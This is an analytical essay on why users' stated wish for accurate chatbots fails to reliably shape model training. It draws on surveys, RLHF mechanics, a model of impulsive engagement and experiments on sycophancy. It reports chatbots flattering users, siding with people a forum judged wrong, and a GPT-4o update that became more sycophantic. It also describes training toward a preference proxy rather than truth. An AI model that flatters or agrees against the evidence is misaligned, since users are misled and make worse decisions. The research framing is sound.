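# Why users' stated demand for accurate AI does not reliably shape model behaviour

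## What users say they want, and how it could reach a model

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in ordinary language, and people use them most often to find information. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), found that 49% of American adults used a chatbot in February 2026 and that 86% of those users searched for information with one.

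People who look things up have an interest in getting true answers, and accuracy is among the things they mention most often when asked about AI. Chatbot companies also get constant feedback from users through votes, ratings, return visits and payments. Neither what users say nor this feedback reliably makes models more accurate, and training sometimes makes them less accurate by favouring answers that please people.

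A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, such as an invented court case. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user beyond what the facts warrant. Hallucination could persist however much users disliked it, because engineers had not worked out how to remove it. That explanation fits sycophancy less well, because training can add it. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that an update had made its GPT-4o model noticeably more sycophantic, and the company withdrew the update within days. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a 2026 measurement by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, which found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

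### What people say when asked

The largest body of evidence on stated demand, meaning what users say they want from a model, comes from Anthropic. For one week in December 2025, the company invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview about AI, and 80,508 people in 159 countries accepted. It published the results in March 2026 as *What 81,000 people want from AI*.

A version of Claude conducted the interviews, working from a set list of questions and improvising follow-ups. One participant later published a full transcript, *anthropic research subject #80,508*. A pop-up in the Claude app had offered them the interview. The interviewer asked what they would have AI do if they could wave a magic wand, then when AI had come close to that, and only then whether AI might develop in ways that went against their values. None of the questions mentioned accuracy, so participants who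 complained about wrong answers probably raised the subject themselves.

Anthropic then had Claude classify the answers. Claude put each person's main hope into a single category but their concerns into as many as applied, and people voiced 2.3 distinct concerns on average. The most common concern was unreliability (26.7%), which included hallucinations, fake citations and the chore of checking everything, ahead of jobs and the economy (22.3%) and loss of human autonomy (21.9%). Sycophancy concerned 10.8% of people. Slightly more, 11.7%, complained of overrestriction, which Anthropic defined as excessive safety measures and the blocking of legitimate requests. These two complaints conflict to some degree, since one is that models are too permissive and the other that they are too strict, although a model could in principle refuse less and disagree more.

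Anthropic also counted how many people discussed particular benefits and harms anywhere in the interview. 37% described unreliability as getting in the way of good decisions (29% had seen this happen and 8% expected it to), while only 22% described AI as helping them decide. Of the five pairs of benefit and harm that Anthropic compared, this was the only one in which more people raised the harm. Nearly half of the lawyers had run into unreliability themselves, yet lawyers also reported the highest rate of actual benefits to their decisions.

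The participants were volunteers who actively used one company's product, which could bias these figures in either direction. Anyone who had abandoned Claude over its mistakes was unlikely to take part, which would make the figures too low. But people who use Claude for demanding work may notice more mistakes than the average chatbot user, which would make them too high.

The coding is also a weak point, because a model sorted the answers and the boundaries between its categories are unclear. Anthropic illustrates "misinformation", a category separate from unreliability at 13.6%, with a complaint about an assistant that "sounds sure but is often wrong". That complaint fits unreliability at least as well. One person can also fall under several categories, so adding the percentages to get a total for accuracy could count some people more than once.

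The most serious limit is that a count of mentions doesn't show how much each concern matters to people. Anthropic notes that unreliability often came up alongside other worries instead of as the main one, and that concern about jobs was the best predictor of how people felt about AI overall. Nobody had to say how much speed, warmth or money they would give up for fewer errors. Accuracy is also not among the nine categories of hope, which include professional excellence, personal transformation and free time. People seem to want accuracy as a condition of getting other things, and they mention it when it is missing.

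Surveys of the wider public show a similar but weaker pattern. Pew Research Center's *Why don’t people use chatbots?* (2026) covers the half of American adults who never use one, drawn from the same representative sample of 5,119. Given five possible reasons, 76% cited distrust of the information's accuracy, and 45% called it a major reason. Lack of interest (83%, and 60% major) and worry about personal data (79%, and 54% major) ranked higher. Only 5% of these non-users thought it very or extremely likely that they would start within a year, so a more accurate chatbot might not attract many of them soon. Among Americans as a whole, YouGov (2026) found a nearly even split, with 47% trusting AI a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information and 45% trusting it not much or not at all.

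The stated demand for accurate AI is real and widespread, and a good part of it comes from experience. How strongly users want accuracy compared with other things is unknown.

### How companies train a chatbot

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing. The resulting model contains a lot of information but is a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model, answered George W. Bush but followed it with text about gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had been trained further, gave his name and dates in office and stopped. Both models had the fact, but the further training, called post-training, changed how they used it.

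Lambert divides post-training into three methods:

- Instruction fine-tuning shows the model examples of good answers, from which it picks up the question-and-answer format.
- Preference fine-tuning adjusts the model towards answers that people like better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the main technique.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives the model tasks whose results a computer can check, such as mathematics problems, and rewards correct results.

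Users' wants reach a model mainly through preference fine-tuning. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. That person may be a user or a rater, who is paid by a company to judge answers but doesn't need them. These choices are recorded as preference data. Training requires more judgments than people could make by hand, so engineers use the data to train a second model, the reward model, to estimate how much people would like any given answer. The usual method treats each comparison as a match between two answers and calculates ratings from the wins. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

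*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits RLHF with significant gains in truthfulness as well as helpfulness. But the score measures what people preferred rather than what is true, and Lambert calls such a signal "at best a proxy objective". He also describes preference fine-tuning as largely a matter of style, and a change in style can make a wrong answer more attractive as easily as a right one.

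Companies train models on several reward signals. OpenAI's include whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them, and OpenAI says the relative weighting of these signals shapes how the model behaves. A company can therefore train for correctness directly, whatever its users click on. Once it has a candidate model, it usually runs an A/B test, giving different versions of the product to randomly chosen groups of users and comparing how the groups behave. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

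### Three routes from a want to a model

Stated demand can reach a model directly if someone at the company reads what users said and acts on it. Anthropic tells participants in the December interviews that it will use their responses to improve its models, among other purposes. But whether to act on them is entirely up to the company, and most users never give an interview. What those other users want can reach a model only through what they do, and it may not reach the model at all.

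Preference data reflects users' demand for accuracy only if the person judging the answers notices the error and chooses the accurate answer even when the wrong one is warmer, longer or better laid out. A rater must also care about the error as much as a user who was going to act on the answer. The reward model must then learn to reward accuracy itself rather than the confident tone or tidy formatting that often comes with it. Finally, the company must give this signal enough weight against the others.

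Many product metrics measure engagement, such as daily return rate or time spent, which companies treat as a sign of value. An error affects these metrics only if the user discovers it and acts differently as a result before the test ends. Even then, the metric may move in the wrong direction. A user who sends three more messages to straighten out a bad answer raises the message count. Total use can also grow while trust falls. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), written for the polling firm Morning Consult, found that the share of Americans using chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. The share who did not trust AI at all rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026. The people using chatbots and the people who distrust AI may be largely different, and distrust of AI covers much more than wrong answers, but a company that tracked only the number of users would have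 missed the rise in distrust.

Competition for customers could in theory make models more accurate even if the votes and metrics were useless, because a firm with an inaccurate model would lose business to a better one. This requires that customers can tell which product is more accurate, that enough of them care to switch or pay more, and that the extra revenue exceeds the cost of the improvement. There is some evidence that quality affects adoption. In late 2025, Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans about 14 kinds of workplace task and found that people were more willing to have AI involved in the tasks they thought it did well. However, their willingness depended on how competent they perceived AI to be, and a firm can raise that perception by making its model sound competent.

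The routes overlap in practice. A company can use the same thumbs-up vote to judge an A/B test and to train the next model, so misreading the vote can distort both the test's conclusion and the model's training.

### Three explanations that are easy to confuse

When a model ends up less accurate than users say they would like, and engineers could have made it better, people tend to reach for one of these explanations:

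1. Users do not really want accuracy, or want it much less than they say. They prefer agreement, and the model gives them what they prefer.
2. Users want accuracy but cannot recognise it. They choose the wrong answer because it looks right.
3. Users want accuracy and recognise it, but firms earn too little from providing it.

But the same data can fit more than one of them. Imagine that people compare 100 pairs of answers, each with one correct answer and one that contains an error. They pick the correct answer whenever they notice the error. Otherwise they choose by tone, and the wrong answer has the nicer tone in two thirds of those cases. If they notice 40 of the errors, the correct answer wins those 40 pairs and 20 of the remaining 60, for a total of 60. If they notice only 10, it wins those 10 pairs and 30 of the remaining 90, so the wrong answer wins 60 to 40. The two tie when people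 notice 25 errors. Below that, an analyst would conclude that people prefer errors, even though they all want the truth and pick the correct answer whenever they can identify it.

An experimenter can tell the first two explanations apart by pointing out the error and letting people choose again. People who stick with the pleasing answer did not want accuracy enough, while those who switch had failed to recognise which answer was more accurate. Supporting the explanation about firms would require cases where users plainly favour the more accurate answer and the company could supply it but does not, because the improvement would earn too little.

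The explanations call for different remedies. Expert raters and better checking tools would help users who cannot spot errors. They would do little for users who want to hear that they are right, and little to change a firm's financial incentives. All the explanations can be true at once, for different people or questions. Someone asking for a tax deadline probably wants the correct date, but someone asking whether they were right to leave their partner may want reassurance.

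The Anthropic interviews don't show which of these explanations is right, but they do rule out some extreme versions. 29% of participants said they had seen unreliability damage decisions, so users evidently catch some errors. They may catch them late. One researcher described answers that were "internally consistent, confident, and wrong in subtle but compounding ways". Interviews also can't capture errors that nobody noticed. The participants who did notice errors were still active users, which fits the view that firms lose little when their models make mistakes. It fits equally well with users caring less about accuracy than they say, or having sensibly decided that a flawed tool is worth having, as many of the lawyers apparently had.

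## Stated preference, revealed preference and regret

Many of the people who told Anthropic about unreliable answers kept using Claude. Their behaviour suggests that they can tolerate a fair amount of inaccuracy, even though they say they want accuracy.

A stated preference is what a person says they want, such as accurate AI. A revealed preference is what a person's choices imply they want. An observer who sees someone pick one option over other available ones infers that the person wanted it more, and this inference is only as reliable as the observer's assumptions about how people choose.

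### Why trust choices over words?

Economists have traditionally put more weight on choices. The argument has four premises:

1. Talk is free. A person who tells an interviewer that accuracy matters gives up nothing by saying so, and may say it because it sounds respectable.
2. Choices cost something. Anyone who asks a chatbot and acts on the answer has spent time on it, passed up other sources and taken on the risk of being wrong.
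3. People pick what they expect to serve them best, and they know their own needs better than an observer does.
4. The observer knows which options people had and what they knew about each one.

If all of this holds, people who keep using a chatbot that makes mistakes have judged it worth having, mistakes included.

Interviews with people who get news from chatbots give that conclusion some support. CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026), from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, describes 20 interviews by Northwestern University researchers. All 20 participants preferred using AI to going directly to a news publisher. "They know the answers they are getting are not perfect," said Nick Hagar, one of the researchers, but they found the convenience worth it for most purposes. Participants still turned to established outlets for deeper research and high-stakes stories.

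A separate study from the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), a research organisation, found much the same. For *Action, Ease & Personalization*, Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues (2026) interviewed 53 people in the United States and India who used chatbots at least once a week, and watched them use chatbots over a shared screen. Many interviewees mentioned outdated, inaccurate or partial answers, but none called this a deal breaker. They liked the speed, the clean layout, the upbeat tone and being able to ask for a simpler or more detailed version. Some Indian interviewees asked a chatbot what a visa application required, then confirmed the steps on the official website. This is a sensible way to use an unreliable source, because it reserves checking for the cases where an error would do the most harm.

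These samples are small and drawn from people who had already adopted chatbots (CNTI recruited only weekly users), so they exclude anyone who had quit because of wrong answers. Such people may be common. In an August 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,153 American adults, 75% never got news from chatbots and fewer than 1% preferred them to other sources. A 2026 international survey by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, found that 44% of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, against 17% of non-users. More than half of the users therefore did not express trust but used chatbots anyway, which could reflect either a deliberate trade-off or habit.

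### Where the argument breaks down

The CNTI interviews also contain evidence against the argument. Interviewees tended to treat cited sources as a guarantee of accuracy, and they rarely clicked through to them. Participants in the Northwestern study similarly reasoned that if they trusted CNN, they could trust an answer that cited it. But when the Tow Center tested chatbots, it found misattributed quotes and fabricated links. People who rely on citations this way have accepted a risk without knowing how large it is, so their choice is weak evidence of how much risk they would accept if they knew.

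They also checked answers that contradicted their assumptions. They were likely to miss an error that fit what they already believed, unless the stakes were high enough to prompt a check.

People can only choose among the options available to them. CNTI's interviewees were comparing chatbots with websites full of advertisements, sidebars and paywalls. Picking the chatbot over such a site doesn't show that someone would reject an equally convenient chatbot that makes fewer errors, since that wasn't an option. Some interviewees would hesitate to switch even if a better chatbot came along, because they had spent time customising one system and their long chat history helped it personalise its answers.

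A chatbot saves effort immediately, while the harm from an error may come weeks later and be hard to trace to the answer that caused it. People tend to give too much weight to whatever comes first. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults' views on AI dependence, participants described feeling more efficient but also losing ability and confidence. These losses also come later than the benefit, though they aren't factual errors.

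Finally, people act on impulse. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who finds that they have eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that the host will move it out of reach.

### A model of users with inconsistent preferences

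Kleinberg and his co-authors turned this example into a mathematical model of online platforms. Each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the model counts only the reflective self's gains and losses as the user's welfare. The user works through a series of items, such as posts or videos. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one automatically. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. Four quantities determine what happens:

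- Value, $v$, is the average benefit of an item to the reflective self for as long as that self remains interested.
- The outside option, $W$, is what the user could have gained elsewhere in the time one item takes.
- Span, $q$, is the probability after each item that the reflective self still wants more.
- Moreishness, $p$, is the probability that an item pulls the user on to the next one regardless.

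A visit has a wanted part and an unwanted part. The wanted part lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average, and the user gains $v-W$ on each. Once the reflective self has had enough, impulse keeps the user there for another $p/(1-p)$ items on average. These have no value to the reflective self and cost $W$ each. The expected length of a session, $T$, and its expected net value to the user, $S$, are therefore:

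$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If $S$ would be negative, the reflective self stays away altogether and both quantities are zero.

Suppose that $v = 3$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.5$. The user wants two items on average and gains 2 from each, so a session without any moreishness is worth 4. Here is what happens as the company makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else:

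| Moreishness ($p$) | Items per session ($T$) | Net value to the user ($S$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |

A company that tracked only session length would see it triple and then collapse. Engagement peaks exactly where the user gets nothing out of visiting.

Longer sessions can also mean that users are better off. If moreishness stays at zero and the span rises from 0.5 to 0.8, sessions again grow from two items to five, but a session is now worth 10. The company sees five items either way, so it can't tell from session length whether it has made its users better or worse off.

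Engagement can be a misleading measure of value to the user even when nobody acts on impulse. If moreishness stays at zero while the span rises to 0.75 and the value of each item falls to 1.5, sessions double to four items but their worth to the user halves, from 4 to 2. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. A chatbot fits this description if it takes four exchanges to reach an answer it could have given in two, or if it makes an error and then helps to fix it.

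They prove that if the content that maximises engagement is worse for users than the best content available, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value per item. Conversely, when nothing on offer is very moreish and everything has about the same value, maximising engagement is close to the best a company can do for its users. Cutting moreishness to zero isn't always right, because the qualities that make content harder to put down can also make it more worthwhile.

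The company in this model has no interest in profit. It tries to make its users happy but fails because it assumes their behaviour shows what they want. Improving its motives would not fix this unless it also had more accurate information.

The model describes feeds and applies imperfectly to chatbots. A feed keeps supplying items, whereas a chatbot usually waits for the user to type, which gives the user a chance to reflect and leave. Impulse may matter more when users decide whether to accept an answer without checking it than when they decide whether to ask another question.

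A bigger problem is the assumption that users can accurately estimate what a visit is worth to them, which fails when they don't detect errors. For example, a user with no impulsive self and a span of 0.5 might think each answer is worth 3 when errors have reduced its true value to 0.5. The user expects to gain 4 from a session but loses 1, and keeps coming back. In the original model, a company that drives its users' welfare below zero finds out when they quit, but with hidden errors it may never find out.

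### What people want when they stop to think

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) measured both kinds of preference in the same people, American social media users aged 19 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and respond to them as they normally would. They then saw eight different posts from the same categories and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they would want in an ideal feed. The researchers classified content as high or low quality partly by NewsGuard's reliability ratings of news outlets.

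Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but they did not engage with those sources significantly more. In follow-up interviews, 20 of them each built a feed from 15 posts for one of three fictional young people. These feeds resembled a ranking by engagement less than randomly assembled feeds did. Eleven participants said the feed should be trustworthy or accurate, and five said it should be entertaining.

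The study can't show how common the gap is, because the researchers deliberately excluded the four people without one. Their definition was also broad. Participants qualified if they engaged with low-quality news in the mock feed and then gave that category no more than one of their ten coins, so a moment's curiosity while scrolling could be enough. The one-minute timer and the instruction to respond instinctively encouraged impulsive behaviour, while the coin task encouraged reflection. Building a feed for somebody else may also bring out what people think others ought to read.

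Four of the 20 built feeds much like the ones engagement ranking produces. Two were deliberately thinking like a social media company that wants to hold people's attention. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but didn't know which outlets were reliable. Time to reflect doesn't help much if people lack the knowledge to act on what they want.

For chatbots, the closest evidence comes from Cheng, Lam and colleagues' *LLMs as Oracles* (2026). They asked 52 Americans who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters to run their chat histories through an analysis tool. The histories contained 140,834 messages, sent between December 2022 and August 2026. A language model picked out personal questions and sorted them by whether the user wanted the chatbot to supply a judgment, decision or script, or to help them work one out. "What should my fitness goals be?" would count as asking for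 a decision, while asking for ways to identify fitness goals would count as asking for help. Most of these questions have no correct answer, so the study measures reliance on AI and provides no direct evidence about accuracy.

Participants knew their own habits poorly. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named the role in which they used AI most. Having the chatbot decide something ranked fourth in their own reports but first in their messages. When they saw the results, 35 expressed surprise, and one "felt a little gross" about having asked so often what to do. Of the 52, 23 said they used AI more than they ideally would, 25 said about the right amount and 4 said too little. Asked for one change they would make, 19 said they would rely less on AI for judgments and decisions, 7 wanted to use AI more and 6 planned no change.

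So a large minority regretted how they used AI, and about half were content even after seeing the evidence. The wording may have contributed to the regret. The tool labelled the two kinds of use "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and few people would be proud of a high score on the first. Cheng and colleagues report no answers from before the analysis for comparison, and they did not test whether anyone's habits changed afterwards.

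They also ran an experiment that bears more directly on how companies train models. They retrained four small language models to leave more of the judgment to the user, and 198 people compared the old answers with the new ones. People asked to pick the answer they preferred chose the new one 46% of the time. People asked to pick the answer they would prefer if they wanted to reason about the situation themselves chose it 53% of the time. The difference is small, and the second instruction came close to telling people which answer to pick. But a company has to choose which question to ask, and asking only the first would train its model to judge for the user, while asking the second would train it to do so less.

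### Is it paternalistic to call a choice mistaken?

Someone who takes a quick answer over a carefully checked one may be making an informed choice. Suppose checking takes ten minutes, one answer in 20 is wrong, and a wrong answer wastes an hour. Unchecked errors then waste an average of three minutes per answer, so checking would take more time than it saves. An observer who calls this person careless is imposing their own preference for accuracy.

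The model of inconsistent preferences doesn't answer this objection, because its modellers chose to assume that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that one could equally say the person has two conflicting sets of preferences. The reflective self isn't always wiser, either. People at leisure may claim to want more serious news than they would ever enjoy reading. Kim and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to establish anyone's true preferences, but they think preferences stated after reflection come closer than behaviour does.

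I think the objection succeeds against anyone who infers a mistake merely from the fact that people chose the less accurate option.

It fails when people make mistakes by their own standards. Someone who trusts an answer because it cites CNN, when CNN reported no such thing, is wrong about a fact, and an observer can point that out without judging how much accuracy they should want.

A company also doesn't stay neutral by following its users' choices. The host at the party has to decide whether to refill the bowl, and leaving it empty takes nothing away from the guest. Similarly, a company that trains its next model on users' choices is acting on an interpretation of those choices. It can ask whether users understood an option without being paternalistic, though it would be paternalistic to take the option away from people who understood it and still wanted it.

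Several kinds of evidence could distinguish a mistaken choice from a preference the observer merely dislikes. One is whether people choose differently after being shown the error. This test works only if the accurate answer keeps its disadvantages, such as being slower, because people who switch only when it is equally fast did not value accuracy above speed.

Another test is to let people choose a setting before they have a particular question in mind. A user could, for example, set a chatbot to check its sources, even though answers would take longer. People who choose this setting but override it every time they are in a hurry have the kind of internal conflict that the model describes. For feeds, Kleinberg and colleagues similarly suggest watching whether more users volunteer for break reminders as engagement rises. If they do, the extra engagement is probably unwanted. Another sign of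 moreish content is that users leave as soon as a reminder appears.

Regret is weaker evidence than it seems, because people regret bad luck as well as bad decisions. Someone who sensibly skips a ten-minute check will still be annoyed on the day they lose an hour because of it. Whether they say they would skip it again, knowing only what they knew then, is more informative. Whether they change their habits once the annoyance has worn off is more informative still.

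By these tests, the CNTI interviewees were probably right to save their checks for visa applications and legal agreements, but probably mistaken to trust citations they had not opened. If they had known exactly how often chatbots err, they would likely still have saved their checks for those documents, but they probably would not have trusted the unopened citations.

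## Do users prefer agreeable answers?

CNTI's interviewees tended to check an answer when it contradicted what they already thought. Users like them would check a chatbot less often if it usually agreed with them, and they might also prefer it if people enjoy agreement for its own sake. A company that trains on its users' choices would then make its models more agreeable, whether or not the users were right.

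In two recent experiments, people preferred a chatbot that took their side to one that criticised them. In another, making an ordinary chatbot more agreeable made it slightly less popular.

### Agreement, warmth and support

Demand for agreement means wanting an answer to endorse one's belief, plan or conduct. It is easy to confuse with wanting other things from a conversation. Suppose a man skipped a friend's wedding to finish a project at work and asks a chatbot whether that was all right.

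- Warmth is a friendly tone. "I'm really glad you asked me about this" is warm, and the chatbot can go on to tell him that he let his friend down.
- Politeness softens the way the chatbot makes a point. "You may see this differently, but a phone call beforehand would have been fair" is polite criticism.
- Emotional support responds to his feelings. "That sounds like an exhausting week" takes no position on the wedding.
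- Agreement endorses what he did. "Your decision was justified" is agreement, though it is neither warm nor supportive.

Experiments have tested a chatbot's manner separately from whether it agrees with the user. *Designed to Agree* describes two in which a chatbot challenged the political views of 1,035 American adults. One version was blunt. Another hedged and acknowledged the participant's position, and a further version also paraphrased what participants said and asked them questions. People who talked to this last version came away with less extreme views, although it disagreed with them throughout.

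In *Managing Anger* (2026), 1,208 participants recalled an event at work that had made them angry, and a conversation partner helped them see it differently. The partner also validated some participants' feelings. Helping someone reinterpret an event is nearly the opposite of endorsing their first account of it, so a chatbot can support a person emotionally while disagreeing with them.

An agreeable answer can also contradict what the user literally said. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and is told "You did what's right for you". The reply tells the user what they were hoping to hear, which the researchers call social sycophancy.

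Sycophancy in personal disputes is hard to measure because there may be no fact about who was right. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) avoids this problem by having 877 people, in three samples, rate the chatbot's behaviour directly. Cheng and colleagues instead used other people's verdicts as the standard. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only cases where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Eleven leading models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. The forum's verdicts can be mistaken, but it is difficult to explain so large a gap by those mistakes alone.

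### Approval against criticism

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to find out whether people like this behaviour. An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), reported two of the experiments.

In one study, 804 people imagined they had written a forum post. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but OpenAI's GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Some participants read GPT-4o's approving reply, and the others read a reply rewritten with the forum's arguments that they were in the wrong. Each kind of reply came in a warm, casual version and a neutral, machine-like one.

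Participants who read approving replies rated themselves 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions. Tone had no significant effect on that rating or on how right people thought they were. Approval also made the model seem more moral, though by slightly less when the replies were warm. People were evidently responding more to the verdict than to the friendliness. In a separate experiment, 801 people read replies written in a neutral tone, with the same replies attributed either to an AI or to another person. Approval made participants more willing to return in both cases.

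In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds of live chat. The researchers instructed the model to treat their actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the reverse. Approval again raised participants' stated likelihood of returning by 13%. They also rated the approving model's answers as better and trusted it more. Approval also left them 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

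The 13% figure is the relative difference between average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, not the increase in the number of people who would come back. In the live chats, the difference was about 0.6 points, which implies that the critical model scored roughly 4.7. That is above the midpoint, so the average participant was mildly inclined to return even to a chatbot that had just condemned their behaviour.

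Participants also may not have known that they were choosing agreement. Many described the approving model as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and the 2025 version by Cheng and colleagues found such descriptions about as common for the approving model as for the critical one. Participants learned only after giving their ratings that the researchers had fixed the model's stance in advance. Some may have preferred the approving model because they enjoyed hearing that they were right, and others because they believed it had weighed the evidence and found in their favour. The second group wanted an accurate judgment and didn't notice that they hadn't received one.

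The critical model was not designed to be accurate either, since it was instructed to find fault whatever the participant had done. Nobody had independently judged the real conflicts, but some participants had presumably behaved well, and the approving model would have given them the more accurate answer. The study therefore compared two biased advisers. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral one, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval.

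Hall and Hart included an ordinary chatbot in an experiment published online in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. The fullest available description is a Korean article by Lee (2026), *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that plays along"). Each of 438 participants chose a relationship problem that was on their mind and discussed it with a chatbot that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular model with its default behaviour.

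People liked the validating chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot wrote longer messages, developed their thoughts in greater depth and felt they had learned more. The default chatbot had much the same effect as the validating one on both enjoyment and how hard people thought.

Lee reports the direction of these differences but not their size, so they could be anything from trivial to large. Lee also points out that longer messages and a feeling of having learned something don't show that anyone made a better decision, and that each person had only one conversation. The experiment does indicate how an ordinary chatbot compares with one designed to validate people. If the ordinary one already pleases people about as much, a company would gain little by making it more agreeable.

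### Would people like even more agreement?

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this directly in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. In March 2026 they recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each ten decisions from a set of 30, which included dividing money with a stranger, investing in a fund, estimating a tax bill and rating a government policy. Most of the decisions affected how much participants earned.

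Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided straight away or talked to a chatbot for two and a half to four minutes before deciding. The Baseline chatbot had instructions to hold a friendly conversation and keep its replies short. The More Sycophantic chatbot had the same instructions, plus one to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. Each participant used both chatbots, which ran on either GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2.

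Even the Baseline chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration that supported the participant's leaning than one that opposed it, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported that leaning. For the More Sycophantic chatbot, the gap was 59 points and the share was 77%. The Baseline chatbot also tended to agree with and flatter participants in all 30 tasks.

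Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% predicted that such a chatbot would push people further in the direction they were already leaning. To test this, the experimenters compared the choices of people who leaned towards a high answer (sending the stranger a lot of money, for example) with those of people who leaned towards a low one. Without a chatbot, the two groups' average choices were 1.03 standard deviations (a measure of how widely choices varied) apart. A conversation with the Baseline chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, while the More Sycophantic chatbot left it practically unchanged.

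The most likely reason is that 38% of the considerations still supported the other side. Someone leaning towards a large gift has probably already thought of the reasons for generosity, so one reason for caution may influence them more than several further reasons to give.

The conversations also made people somewhat more accurate. On tasks with a correct answer, such as the tax bill, participants who used the Baseline chatbot made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller than those who used no chatbot. The More Sycophantic chatbot raised people's certainty by more than the Baseline did but reduced their errors by less, though the difference in errors was not always statistically significant. A company that judged its chatbot by how confident users felt afterwards would have seen the extra sycophancy as an improvement.

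Participants themselves did not rate it as one. After each conversation they scored the chatbot from 1 to 5 for usefulness and enjoyment, and said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a future conversation. Here is how the extra sycophancy changed their answers, next to the effect of using the newer model:

| | Average | Effect of more sycophancy | Effect of GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o |
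|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1 to 5) | 3.52 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment (1 to 5) | 3.51 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Wanted the same chatbot again | 65% | −1.5 points | +5 points |

All the effects of sycophancy are small. The statistical evidence is strong for the drop in usefulness, reasonably strong for the drop in enjoyment, and weaker for the drop in demand for the same chatbot (p < 0.10). If extra sycophancy made no difference to demand, chance would still produce a gap this big almost one time in ten. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that people wanted more sycophancy, but it is weak evidence that they would leave a chatbot because of it.

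### Have models become more agreeable?

If users rewarded every increase in agreement, and companies responded to those rewards, newer models should be more sycophantic than older ones. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies and counted the considerations for and against the user's leaning in each reply.

Every model raised more considerations for than against. About 65% of the models were less sycophantic than the Baseline chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than the More Sycophantic one. The first few models released were somewhat more balanced. Sycophancy has trended slightly upward since 2024, but the trend is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.136). Even if the trend is real, models would take about ten years at that rate to become as sycophantic as the More Sycophantic chatbot.

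This is useful evidence against a steady race towards flattery, but it has limits. The models all ran on Conlon and Schwardmann's instructions, which asked for replies of around two sentences, while companies' own products use different instructions. The researchers scored almost a quarter of the replies as perfectly balanced because they contained no considerations on either side, which pulls every model towards the middle and could hide differences between them. The comparison could also miss a brief episode like OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update. The opening messages were about topics such as lotteries and savings, so the trend could differ for relationship advice.

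### Why the results differ

The most important difference between the experiments is what they compared. Cheng and colleagues compared a model that approved of users' actions with one that condemned them. They checked that the approving model endorsed actions about as often as leading commercial models do, so their result is a preference for roughly the current level of agreement over almost none. Conlon and Schwardmann compared the current level with a much higher one. A person could prefer the more agreeable chatbot in the first experiment and the less agreeable one in the second without being inconsistent.

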